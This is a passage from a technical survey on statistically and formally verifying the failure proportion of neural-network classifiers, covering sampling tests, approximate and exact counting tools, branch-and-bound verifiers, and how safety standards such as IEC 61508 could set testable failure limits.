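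On four image classifiers, PROVERO used 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws as ProCerDCL, but PROVERO's guarantee is weaker. A fairer comparison is with a version of Li and colleagues' method that gives a verdict even inside the band, and PROVERO used 2.3 to 2.4 times as many draws as that version. Li and colleagues also found that testing a family of nested intervals like PROVERO's took more draws than their single test in all four settings.

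Their measurements also show that a smaller gap requires more draws. In a series of tests on one classifier, halving η from 0.5 to 0.25 percent multiplied the number of draws by 2.8. A fixed sample would have to be about four times as large, but the increase here was smaller because only the tests close to the threshold ran to the limit. Raising the confidence from 99 to 99.9 percent multiplied the number of draws by only 1.4.

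ProCerDCL is mainly for checking compilers, which rewrite a network to make it run faster and can change its rounding errors. Here a failure is an input that the original and compiled networks label differently. Li and colleagues ran 840 tests at a threshold of 0.1 percent, with a median of 13,312 draws; 817 passed, 19 were inconclusive and 4 failed. In another experiment, they tested a compiler with a documented bug that changed the labels of 52 of 10,000 ordinary test images. ProCerDCL failed the compiled network around all 30 images they tried, after a median of about 1,000 draws, and passed it around all 30 once the bug was fixed.

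### Searching for the largest safe radius

Researchers also use these tests to find the largest perturbation radius at which a network passes. Huang and colleagues repeatedly halve the range of possible radii and run the threshold test each time. This assumes that the failing share grows with the radius, which they say is usual but unproven. In a counterexample from Li and colleagues, the input is a single number, the reference is 0, and the network fails only at distances between 1 and 2. Half of the region fails at radius 2, but only 5 percent fails at radius 20. A search can therefore report a large radius even though a smaller one would fail the test.

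Each test in the search also has a chance of error. Li and colleagues calculate that a search with 22 to 32 tests, each at 99 percent confidence, guarantees only 68 to 78 percent confidence overall. Dividing the permitted error among the tests restores the overall guarantee to 99 percent. In their experiments, this took about one and a half times as many draws and changed the radius by less than 1 percent.

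## How well do exact and approximate counting programs work?

If a network fails on one input in a million, an estimate within 0.001 of the true proportion is nearly useless, because it could be zero or a thousand times too high. Small proportions need estimates with a small relative error, such as a guarantee of being within a factor of two of the truth. Random sampling must find a fair number of failures before it can provide this. By the Chernoff bounds, estimating a proportion of one in a million to within 50 percent, with a 0.001 chance of error, takes about 91 million draws. That would take more than eight hours at the speed of Huang and colleagues' tests on ResNet18, and sampling is infeasible for a proportion of 2^(−100).

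Even rare failures can matter. In tests of reinforcement-learning agents, *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found adversarial inputs concentrated in small regions that ordinary testing would probably miss. Counting programs are meant to find such failures by analysing the network's weights as well as running it.

### Telling no failures from one

An estimate with a guaranteed relative error must be zero when the count is zero and positive otherwise, however large the permitted factor. A fast program that produced such estimates for every network could therefore decide whether an adversarial example exists, which is an NP-complete problem. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) conclude that no fast randomised algorithm can guarantee a small relative error for every network unless NP =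 RP. They prove this for binarised networks, whose hidden layers use only the weights 1 and −1, and the clause network gives the same result for ReLU networks.

RP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which some fast randomised algorithm never wrongly answers "yes" and, when the correct answer is "yes", gives it at least half the time. An estimator might occasionally report failures where there are none, so we check the result by running the network. We repeat the earlier search for an adversarial example, using the estimates in place of the oracle, and run the network on the input the search finds. We answer "yes" only if the network fails on that input, so we never wrongly answer "yes".

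Knowing that a network has at least one failure does not make it easier to estimate how many it has. Suppose we add a switch bit and ten spare bits to the input of a network with m failures. With the switch off, the new network ignores the spare bits and behaves like the original. With the switch on, it fails on exactly one input. The new network therefore has 1,024m + 1 failures, which is 1 if the original never fails and at least 1,025 if it does. Even an estimate within a factor of 30 would show whether the original ever fails.

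The exact failing volume of a single neuron with real-valued inputs is #P-hard to compute, but a relative estimate is feasible. The inputs on one side of the neuron's cut form a convex set, and *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (Zhang, Ge and Ma, 2020) describes a fast randomised method for estimating the volume of any convex set. The method starts with a small ball inside the set and surrounds it with larger and larger balls. Each ball contains a piece of the set, and a random walk is used to estimate how much larger each piece is than the one before. Multiplying these ratios by the volume of the first ball gives the total. No ratio is extreme, so each needs only a modest number of samples. Programs based on this idea handle dozens of dimensions, and up to 100 for some simple shapes, whereas an exact method that starts from the same inequalities handles about 10. But the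 failing inputs of a network with hidden layers need not form a convex set, or even a connected one.

### Halving the set of failures

Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1983 that relative approximation is feasible with an NP oracle. Programs now add random *parity constraints*. Each constraint includes each input bit with probability one half, and a coin toss decides whether the sum of the included bits must be even or odd. Any given input meets the constraint with probability one half, and for two different inputs these events are independent. Each constraint therefore removes about half of the failures, wherever they lie in the region.

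The network with eight possible inputs fails on 011, 100, 101 and 111. If x1 + x3 must be even, 101 and 111 remain, and doubling that number of failures gives the correct count of four. If x1 + x2 must be odd, three failures remain and the estimate is six. If x1 + x2 must be even, only 111 remains and the estimate is two. The estimates are right on average, but a single estimate is unreliable when so few failures remain.

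The estimate improves with more survivors. After i constraints, the average number of survivors is μ = m/2^i. Any two inputs survive independently of each other, so the variance is at most μ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the number of survivors differs from μ by μ/2 or more with probability at most 4/μ, which is 4 percent when μ is 100. A network with 2^700 failures needs about 693 constraints to leave roughly 100 survivors, and the estimate is then as accurate as for a network with a thousand failures.

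We then use the oracle to list the failures that meet all the constraints. After each one, we ask whether there is another that is not yet on the list. This question is still in NP, because checking a few sums takes very little time.

A fast randomised algorithm with an NP oracle is therefore enough for relative approximation, which puts approximation within the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. Toda's theorem shows that exact counting is at least as hard as every level of the hierarchy. If approximation were as hard as exact counting, the hierarchy would collapse to its third level.

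The same method answers the threshold question when p and θ are known to differ by a factor of two, even if θ is 2^(−500). So a tiny threshold does not make the question PP-complete unless p can also be close to θ in relative terms.

### From parity constraints to a working program

ApproxMC, the leading program of this kind, counts the satisfying assignments of a formula and uses a SAT solver in place of the oracle. The user chooses a tolerance ε and an error probability δ, and the estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, give the limit on the number of solutions to list as

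9.84 × (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) × (1 + 1/ε)²,

which is about 72 for ε = 0.8 and 1,299 for ε = 0.1. If the formula has fewer solutions than this, ApproxMC returns the exact count. Otherwise it searches for a number of constraints that leaves fewer, lists the survivors, and doubles their number once per constraint. It repeats this with new constraints and returns the median.

NPAQ, a tool that Baluta and colleagues built in 2019, uses ApproxMC to count failures of binarised networks. Each hidden neuron in such a network checks whether the number of true literals among its inputs reaches a cut-off, as in x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2. NPAQ writes this check as clauses that describe a small sorting circuit. The circuit puts the 1s first, so the neuron in this example fires if the second sorted bit is 1.

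The circuit adds variables, which can make the count wrong. For example, x1 + x3 ≥ 2 has one solution, but its clauses have two because they leave the first sorted bit free. NPAQ therefore makes ApproxMC count each setting of the input bits once, and only if it extends to a solution of the whole formula.

Baluta and colleagues trained 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters and turned questions about them into 1,056 formulas. The largest formulas had about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses. With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, NPAQ solved 97.1 percent of the 1,056 formulas, each within 24 hours. Of the 31 timeouts, 27 came from the largest design, which had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons.

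The tests on handwritten digits used images shrunk to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons mislabelled on average 11 percent of the images that differed from a reference in at most two pixels, and 22 percent of those that differed in five. Simpler methods can handle cases like these. Only 5,051 images lie within two pixels of the reference, so a program can run the network on all of them and get the exact count. There are 75 million images that differ in five pixels, but 100 random draws are enough to match NPAQ's guarantee when 22 percent of the images are mislabelled.

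NPAQ should have a clear advantage over random sampling when failures are rare in a huge region, but the published experiments mostly do not test this. For one set of formulas, NPAQ counted the inputs on which a backdoor trigger worked, out of up to 2^96. The reported shares ranged from 0.15 to 70 percent, so a few thousand random samples would have given equally good estimates.

Tightening ε from 0.8 to 0.1 made NPAQ about 16 times slower, in line with the longer lists of solutions, but changed the counts by at most about 10 percent. The estimates are therefore probably much more accurate than the guarantee requires. The paper's finding that a network had more adversarial examples after training meant to protect it, in 11 of 16 comparisons, depends on this extra accuracy because the differences are all smaller than a factor of two. The guarantee alone cannot establish which network is better,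 since it allows each count to be off by a factor of 1.8 in either direction, with a 20 percent chance of a larger error.

### Checking the counter

A user of NPAQ also has to trust ApproxMC and its SAT solver, which are complicated programs. Tan and colleagues wrote a proof of ApproxMC's guarantee that a computer can check, and a second program that checks individual runs. This checker can easily verify the solutions the solver lists, but it needs a proof from the solver to confirm that no others meet the constraints. Although ApproxMC calls its solver many times, the checker needs such proofs for only a few calls, and the number of those calls depends on δ, not on the size of the formula.

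The checker fully certified 84.7 percent of the runs that had produced a certificate, within the same time and memory limits as the counter. The project also found a bug in how the solver handled parity constraints, a slight bias in the random bits, an infinite loop on some random seeds and minor flaws in the original analysis. No user had reported any of the bugs. The certificate covers only the formula, so someone who counts adversarial examples this way still has to trust the translation from network to formula and the source of random bits.

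### Exact counting by splitting the region

Marzari and colleagues count failures exactly by using a standard verifier to check whether any input in a region fails and whether any is safe. If none fails, the region's count is zero, and if none is safe, the count is the region's size. If the region contains both kinds of input, the program splits it in half and repeats the checks on each half. They counted the 8,951 failures in their small example this way.

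On the eight-input network, the program first splits on x1 and then on x2. The part that starts with 00 is wholly safe, and the part that starts with 10 fails throughout. The other two parts are mixed, so the program splits them into single inputs. The failing parts contain two, one and one inputs, for a total of four. This takes 19 questions, more than running the network eight times, so the method saves work only when large parts of the region are uniform. The worst case is a network that fails whenever an odd number of its input bits are 1. Every part with more than one input is mixed, so the program has to split the region into all 2^n single inputs, even though the answer is always half.

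In the experiments, the exact counter took between 196 and 234 minutes on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. With five inputs or more, it did not finish within 24 hours. A two-input grid with steps of 0.001 has only about a million points, and running such a small network on all of them would take seconds.

CountingProVe, the approximate method from the same paper, follows one random path through the splits instead of exploring them all. At each split it tosses a coin to choose a side, and it stops when the exact counter can finish the remaining part within a fraction of a second. After s splits, each failure is in that part with probability 2^(−s), so multiplying the part's count by 2^s gives the correct total on average. If the first split of the eight-input network is on x1, the two sides contain one and three failures, and the estimates are two and six, which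 average to the true count of four.

CountingProVe splits the inputs along their ordinary values. Failures often cluster, so one side of a split may contain nearly all of them. Parity constraints avoid this problem by scattering the inputs. To balance the sides, CountingProVe samples some failures and splits at their median. It also divides each estimate by 2^β to make it a lower bound. By Markov's inequality, the reduced estimate is too high with probability at most 2^(−β). CountingProVe runs t rounds and keeps the smallest result. That result is too high only if every round's estimate is too high, which happens with probability at most 2^(−βt). For β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2^(−7), or 0.8 percent. The same procedure on the safe inputs gives an upper bound on the failures. Marzari and colleagues report the same 99 percent confidence for the resulting interval as for a single bound, but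 either bound can be wrong, so the guarantee for both together is 98.4 percent.

CountingProVe was tested on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues had studied, which have only five input variables. For one network, it put the share of failing inputs between 2.35 and 5.22 percent after four hours, while the exact counter timed out after 24 hours. But testing about 13,000 random inputs gives an interval of the same width at 99 percent confidence, and this takes seconds at most on a network this small.

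CountingProVe could in principle find a positive lower bound even when the share of failures is too small for sampling to detect. However, it chooses its splits by sampling failures, and when it finds none it splits at random. The lower bound is still valid, but it drops to zero if even one round ends in a part without failures. The bound can fall arbitrarily far below the true share, so the method does not conflict with the hardness of relative approximation.

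### Approaching rare failures in stages

Multilevel splitting is a sampling method for rare events, which Stefan Webb and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019. It scores each input by how close the network is to mislabeling it. The program draws random inputs, keeps the tenth closest to being mislabeled, and moves copies of them around at random, rejecting any move that takes a copy back past the cutoff for that tenth. It repeats this with the new inputs until they are mislabeled. If this takes six stages, the estimated proportion of mislabeled inputs is (1/10)^6, or one in a million.

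With 1,000 independent inputs per stage, the standard error would be about 23 percent of the estimate. Plain sampling would need more than 18 million draws for the same accuracy. The staged method resembles the volume method for convex sets, where the random walk provably reaches every part of the set. In a network, the failures may lie in a region surrounded by inputs with good scores. The walk can then miss that region, which makes the estimate too low and the network look safer than it is.

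In the clause network, a high score can be a poor guide to failures. Suppose the score is the number of true clauses, and the network fails only when all of them are true. Many inputs may make all but one clause true, and moving among them need not lead to a failure even if one exists. Baluta and colleagues object that samplers for rare events lack a guarantee for this reason, and no change to the random walk can provide one for every network in polynomial time unless NP = RP.

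### Bounds that hold with certainty

Recent verifiers compute lower and upper bounds on the failing share instead of an exact count, and tighten them until both lie on the same side of the threshold. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) describes one called PV. For a box of inputs, PV calculates a range that contains every possible output. It adds the box's probability to the lower bound if the range proves that the whole box fails, and reduces the upper bound if the range proves that the whole box is safe. PV splits the undecided boxes, starting with the most probable.

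With a threshold of 20 percent, PV could stop on the eight-input network as soon as it had shown that both inputs starting with 10 fail, because they make up 25 percent of the region. An exact counter also has to determine how many of the other six inputs fail.

For real-valued inputs, PV is certain to finish only if the share differs from the threshold and the boundary between safe and failing inputs has probability zero. If the share equals the threshold, the bounds may close in on it without ever excluding it. The closer the share is to the threshold, the more boxes PV has to settle. Unlike a confidence interval, PV's bounds hold with certainty, apart from rounding errors in the program's arithmetic. Boetius and colleagues leave those errors for later work. In a study of the ACAS Xu networks, PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, an earlier verifier.

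Splitting the input region works badly in high dimensions (*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, 2026). Halving the range of each of 784 pixels once produces 2^784 boxes. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on neurons instead. Each split fixes whether one ReLU is on or off, and the network is linear once all of them are fixed.

The network with eight real-valued inputs from 0 to 1 has two hidden ReLUs, h1 and h2. Each is either active or inactive, which gives four cases. The network gives the wrong label when h1 + h2 is below one half.

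| Case | Failing volume |
|---|---|
| h1 and h2 both zero | 1/6 |
| only h1 positive | 11/48 |
| only h2 positive | 11/48 |
| both positive | 1/12 |

The volumes add up to 17/24, the exact value found earlier by integration. Boxes could only approach this number, because the boundary between safe and failing inputs is slanted.

Wang and Tsiotras added normally distributed noise to an input and asked whether the network kept the right label with probability at least 95 percent. The table gives the share of cases that each program decided within 120 seconds. For BaB-prob, it uses the better of two versions.

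| Networks | Inputs | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Digits, 2 hidden layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 33% | 100% |
| Digits, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 0% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

PV works better on networks with few inputs, and BaB-prob on networks with many. But for each case, BaB-prob must compute the probability of a set with flat faces, which is in general as hard as computing a volume. Wang and Tsiotras prove that their method is always correct if these probabilities are exact, but in their experiments they estimated them by random sampling. Their verdicts therefore hold with a stated confidence, usually above 99.99 percent. Running the network on about 46,000 random inputs also gives 99.99 percent confidence if the true probability is at least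 one percentage point from the threshold.

Other methods describe the set of safe or failing inputs as well as measuring it. *PREMAP* (2024) builds up a set of inputs that all provably give the desired output. If this set fills 90 percent of the region, at most 10 percent can fail. A set that contains all the failures also limits their share, which can't exceed the set's volume. A set that contains all the safe inputs gives no such limit, because it might also contain failures. The number of splits needed to describe the target set exactly can grow exponentially, so *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) considers descriptions that cover only a chosen share of it.

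### What fast results on trained networks mean

The hardness theorems concern the worst case, and some trained networks are easy. BaB-prob decided every case for one CIFAR-10 network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, taking about a hundredth of a second per case. It evidently had to examine very few of the 2^2048 possible on-off combinations of these neurons.

Its success rate on the digit networks fell from 100 to 57 percent as the number of 1,024-neuron layers rose from two to ten. The computation needed may have grown exponentially, or it may have grown more slowly but still enough to exceed the 120-second limit. A timeout also doesn't prove that a network is hard, since BaB-prob decided many cases where PV timed out.

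Good benchmark results also don't show that a counter can handle a network designed to make counting hard. Suppose a counter quickly handles a classifier, and consider a region where each of 300 pixels can either keep its brightness or change by one step. We can treat these choices as the variables of a formula and add a clause network that makes the classifier give a wrong label whenever the formula is true. If the formula has only a few solutions, the altered classifier will almost certainly behave like the original on every random test. But if the original had no failures in the region, the altered classifier has one failure for each solution, so a program that counts the failures has to solve the formula.

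## What must a safety standard based on a failure proportion specify?

Huang and colleagues argue for threshold questions partly on the grounds that many safety standards set a low maximum failure rate. They say an estimated proportion cannot show whether a network complies, because the true value may be above or below the limit. Baluta and colleagues give a similar motivation for PROVERO, citing suggestions that road safety standards should set low failure rates for the perception systems of self-driving cars.

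The objection is correct about an estimate on its own. Suppose the limit is 0.1 percent and a tester finds 40 failures in 48,000 random draws. The estimate is 0.083 percent, but a network exactly at the limit would produce 40 or fewer failures about one time in seven.

A confidence interval solves most of the problem. The intervals in this table have a 1 percent chance of error on each side.

| Failures in 48,000 draws | Estimate | Interval | Compared with a limit of 0.1% |
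|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.042% | 0.023% to 0.069% | below |
| 40 | 0.083% | 0.056% to 0.119% | undecided |
| 80 | 0.167% | 0.126% to 0.215% | above |

The interval shows whether the failure proportion is above or below the limit, unless it contains the limit. A threshold test on the same draws is no more informative. The upper end of the interval is below 0.1 percent exactly when there are at most 32 failures, and a test that wrongly passes networks at most 1 percent of the time has the same cut-off. With 40 failures, the test returns "fail" because it can only return pass or fail, but the evidence is still inconclusive.

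The test that Huang and colleagues propose has such a blind zone between its two thresholds. Their argument is a good reason to state error rates, but not to prefer a threshold test to an estimate with an interval. The interval also shows how far a network is from the limit.

### An example rule

A rule that says only "at most 0.1 percent of inputs may fail" is untestable. Here is a testable version for a network that recognises stop signs:

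- The region contains every image that results from changing each pixel value of one reference photograph by at most 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255.
- After the developer hands over the final network, an independent tester draws images from the region uniformly and independently.
- Any label other than "stop sign" is a failure.
- If the failing share is 0.1 percent or more, the network may pass with probability at most 1 percent.
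- If the failing share is 0.05 percent or less, the network may fail with probability at most 5 percent.
- Between 0.05 and 0.1 percent, either verdict is acceptable.
- The developer gets one attempt.

The threshold θ is 0.1 percent, and either verdict is acceptable in a band just below it. Each part of the rule can change the verdict.

### The region and the distribution

The example covers one photograph, but a standard would need to cover many. For 1,000 photographs, it could require the network to pass a separate test around each one. A network with a failing share of 0.05 percent around every photograph would then almost certainly fail, because each test could have a nearly 5 percent chance of rejecting it. The standard could instead limit the average share by having the tester pick a photograph at random before each draw. This takes no more draws than testing one photograph, but a network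 that mislabels every version of one photograph and no version of the others has an average share of exactly 0.1 percent.

A third option is to require a certain percentage of regions to pass. Huang and colleagues report their results this way. For ResNet18, more than 90 percent of the test images had a failing share below 1 percent when pixel values could change by up to 12.75 steps.

The failure proportion depends on the distribution of inputs as well as the region. Half of the inputs to the eight-input network fail, so the proportion is 50 percent if inputs are drawn uniformly. Suppose instead that each of the three values flips from 0 to 1 independently with probability 0.1. The four failing inputs, 100, 011, 101 and 111, then have probabilities 0.081, 0.009, 0.009 and 0.001. The probability of a failure is now 10 percent, although neither the network nor the region has changed. Baluta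 and colleagues therefore define the proportion as a probability under whatever distribution the analyst chooses.

For a claim about safety in use, the test distribution has to match the inputs the network will receive. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, insists on an exact match and gives the example of critical software that has a maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the software then stops doing its normal job. If that combination never appears in past records but occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will fail there, even though the two input distributions are otherwise identical.

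Ladkin's other example is a program whose developers had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS and assured the assessors that it had none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

Uniform pixel noise is easy to sample, but it doesn't look much like rain or glare, which alter neighbouring pixels together. It also doesn't represent an attacker who searches for failures. A pass under the example rule is therefore evidence only about pixel noise around one photograph.

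### What counts as a failure

Whether a wrong label is dangerous depends on what the system does with it. Huang and colleagues give the example of a network that reads an 80 km/h speed limit as 60, which keeps the car within the law. They also tested ResNet18 on a picture of a car, counting "truck" as an acceptable answer. With pixel changes of up to 42.21 steps, the reported risk of a label other than "car" or "truck" was below 0.1 percent. When only "car" was acceptable, the permitted changes had to be much smaller to achieve the same risk.

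The tester also has to notice every failure, which Ladkin calls perfect failure detection. If a checker misses one failure in five, a network that fails on 0.125 percent of inputs appears to fail on only 0.1 percent. This is a minor problem for small perturbations, because every image in the region should get the reference label, but a serious one for road footage that people have to label by hand.

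A rule must also say what the proportion is a proportion of. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a failing share of 0.1 percent means 36 wrong labels an hour on average. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, convert between the two kinds of limit with

P = 1 − e^(−Ktp),

where p is the probability of failure per input, K is the number of inputs per hour, and P is the probability of at least one failure in t hours. The formula assumes that p is constant and that failures are independent. Successive pictures from a moving car are very similar, so their failures probably come in clusters, and the formula would then overstate the chance of having at least one.

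### Who bears the risk

Butler and Finelli use the standard terms *consumer's risk* for the probability of accepting a bad system and *producer's risk* for the probability of rejecting a good one. The example rule sets the consumer's risk at 1 percent and the producer's risk at 5 percent because a wrong pass would harm road users, whereas a wrong failure wastes the manufacturer's time and money.

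The position of the band also determines who bears the risk, so two standards with the same 0.1 percent limit can give quite different protection. If the band lies below the limit, the manufacturer bears the risk, since a network with a share of 0.08 percent complies but may still fail the test. If the band ran from 0.1 to 0.2 percent instead, as in PROVERO's design, a network with a share of 0.15 percent could pass without the test having made an error.

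### From the rule to a verdict

The number of failures in N independent draws follows a binomial distribution. The tester needs an N and a cut-off c that keep both errors within their limits. For each cut-off, the 1 percent limit on the consumer's risk determines the smallest N, and the tester can then check the producer's risk.

| Failures allowed | Draws for a consumer's risk of 1% | Probability that a network with a share of 0.05% fails |
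|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,603 | 90% |
| 10 | about 20,100 | 43% |
| 20 | about 33,100 | 16% |
| 32 | about 47,800 | just under 5% |

The tester rounds up to 48,000 images and passes the network if it mislabels at most 32. A network that mislabels exactly 0.1 percent of images has a 0.9 percent chance of passing, and one that mislabels 0.05 percent has a 4.7 percent chance of failing. The test takes 16 seconds at ResNet18's speed in the earlier experiments, about a third of a millisecond per image.

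If the network mislabels 27 of the images, it passes, and the tester can say with 99 percent confidence that its failing share is below 0.087 percent. With 40 wrong labels it would fail, even though its estimated share of 0.083 percent is below the limit. The manufacturer could fairly object that the network may well meet the limit. The remedy is to agree on a narrower band before the test. Starting the band at 0.075 percent instead of 0.05 percent would take about 225,000 draws, or 75 seconds.

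### Tests that allow no failures

The simplest test passes a network only if no draw fails. A network with a failing share of θ gets through N draws without a failure with probability (1 − θ)^N. For 95 percent confidence this must be at most 0.05, so

N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − θ),

which is approximately 3/θ.

| Limit | Draws for 95% confidence | Draws for 99% confidence | Time for 95% at 3,000 images a second |
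|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 1 second |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | 17 minutes |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion | 12 days |

No test of the same kind can reach this confidence with fewer draws, but a network's failure proportion must be far below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. With 2,995 draws, a network whose failure proportion is half the limit passes only 22 percent of the time. To pass 95 percent of the time, its failure proportion must be about one fifty-eighth of the limit.

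At 95 percent confidence, the calculation shows that a network at or above the limit would pass at most one time in 20. Ladkin describes this confidence level as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true, which is not quite the same. The probability that a particular network complies also depends on how good the submitted networks tend to be. If every submitted network is above the limit, every pass is wrong, whatever the confidence level.

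### Testing again after a failure

If a developer may repeat the test without limit, almost any network will eventually pass. A network whose failure proportion is exactly at the limit of one in a thousand passes the 2,995-draw test 5 percent of the time, so after 14 attempts it has probably passed at least once. A network with twice the permitted proportion passes about one time in 400, so at one second per attempt the developer can expect a pass within seven minutes.

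Testing many networks and submitting the one that passes has the same effect. If a developer trains 100 variants whose failing shares are exactly at the limit, a test with a consumer's risk of 1 percent will pass one of them on average. The example rule therefore gives the developer one attempt in total, however many networks it trains.

A standard can permit more attempts if it divides the risk among them in advance. The first attempt might get half of a 5 percent allowance, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5 percent. For a limit of one in a thousand, the first failure-free test then takes about 3,690 draws, and each later test takes about 690 more than the one before. All attempts count, including those the developer would prefer not to report.

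Test results for a network also don't apply after it is retrained. Retraining can alter every weight, so it may remove the failures that the test found and create others elsewhere. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on software reliability, likewise treats conventional software changed after a failure as a new item rather than a repaired one.

Reusing the old test images makes the problem worse. In the extreme case, a network could memorise the correct labels for all 2,995 images and be certain to pass without improving on the rest of the region. A retrained network needs to be tested on fresh draws that its developer has not seen, and that test counts as another attempt.

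Using the improvement from earlier repairs as evidence instead can require an impractical amount of testing. For ordinary software, reliability growth models fit a curve to the failure rates of successive versions. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. The model predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the level Butler and Finelli wanted for flight control, and that finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. This prediction assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data.

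### IEC 61508

None of the main standards and laws gives a numerical limit for the share of inputs on which a neural network may fail. The closest is IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic control systems, such as the shutdown system of a chemical plant. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure probabilities. The table below shows these bands, as Intertek (2026) reproduces them from the 2010 edition, and the failure-free experience that Ladkin calculates is needed for 95 percent confidence in the upper end of each band.

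| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Failure-free demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
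| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

The figures per demand are for systems that act only occasionally, and those per hour are for systems that act often or continuously. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that the lower end of each range is the best rate anyone may claim under the standard. It does not oblige a SIL 4 system to fail at least once in 100,000 demands, as a literal reading would suggest.

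These bands apply to a complete safety function, including its hardware. Ladkin notes that IEC 61508 sets no explicit numerical requirement of this kind for software, whose failures it classifies as systematic, not random. A program that fails on an input will fail on it every time. According to the chapter on modes of operation, however, the inputs may still arrive at random, which makes the failures random too. A neural network's failure proportion involves the same kind of randomness, since the network's label for each image is fixed and only the choice of image is random.

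Others read the bands more broadly. An article in the SCSC Newsletter, a publication for safety engineers, argues that they also imply a target for software, because a function cannot meet its target if its software fails more often than the whole function is allowed to.

Even then, the per-demand figure differs from p, because IEC 61508 defines it as average unavailability, the chance that the system is out of action when a demand arrives. A network that is always ready to answer has zero unavailability, however often its answers are wrong. The chapter therefore concludes that the two numbers cannot strictly be compared. The per-hour figure, however, matches the failure rate in the usual statistical model.

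According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for software, and highly recommends it at SIL 4, but notes that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reproduces the numbers of failure-free demands given in an annex to the standard. For a limit of one failure in a thousand demands, the annex requires 3,000 at 95 percent confidence, rounded from 2,995. Ladkin considers the annex too brief for engineers without statistical training.

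Such engineers may overlook the condition that each trial must be independent of the system's past. Ladkin describes a typical client who has logged about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and claims SIL 3. But an operating system keeps information from one moment to the next, so a single trial is everything that happens between start-up and shutdown. Such a sequence hardly ever recurs, which makes it almost impossible to show that future inputs will follow the same distribution. A network that labels one image at a time meets the condition easily because it keeps no information between images, but one that tracks objects through a video meets it only if each trial is a whole video.

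### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe require catastrophic failures of airliner systems to be extremely improbable, which their guidance puts at about one per billion flight hours. This rate applies to failure conditions of a system, such as the loss of all flight controls. For software, regulators rely on a strict development process with extensive reviews and tests rather than asking developers to prove the rate by counting errors.

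Butler and Finelli explained why testing could not replace that process. Their example is a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one failure per billion hours. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would still be too little data to keep the test's error rates small.

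Neural networks can run faster than real time, but testing still takes too long. If a flight control system processes ten inputs a second, the conversion formula gives a permitted failure probability of 2.8 × 10^(−15) per input. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the system meets this limit takes about 10^15 draws without a failure. At 3,000 draws a second, that is about 11,000 years on one processor, or 11 years on a thousand.

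The testing time required depends on how many inputs the system receives per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month would take only 16 days to test to the same standard, at a tenth of a second per test. They don't think this helps in practice, because flight control needs inputs far more often than once a month, and slower systems usually take longer to process each one. A low input rate could help when testing a network that acts only in rare emergencies, provided that the tester can sample realistic emergencies.

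Another approach is to take a majority vote among several systems. Suppose three networks each fail on 0.1 percent of inputs. If their failures are independent, two or more fail on about three inputs in a million. But if the failures overlap as unfavourably as possible, two or more fail on 0.15 percent of inputs, so the vote can fail more often than a single network. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

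A standard therefore can't use separate tests of a voting system's parts to establish the system's reliability. The tester has to measure how often the parts fail together, which takes as many draws as testing the combined system directly. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim for software on scientific grounds are fairly modest.

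### ISO/IEC 24029

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is specifically about the robustness of neural networks, but its parts cover methods. Part 1, a technical report (ISO/IEC, 2021), gives an overview. Part 2, a full standard (ISO/IEC, 2023), covers formal methods, which can produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer.

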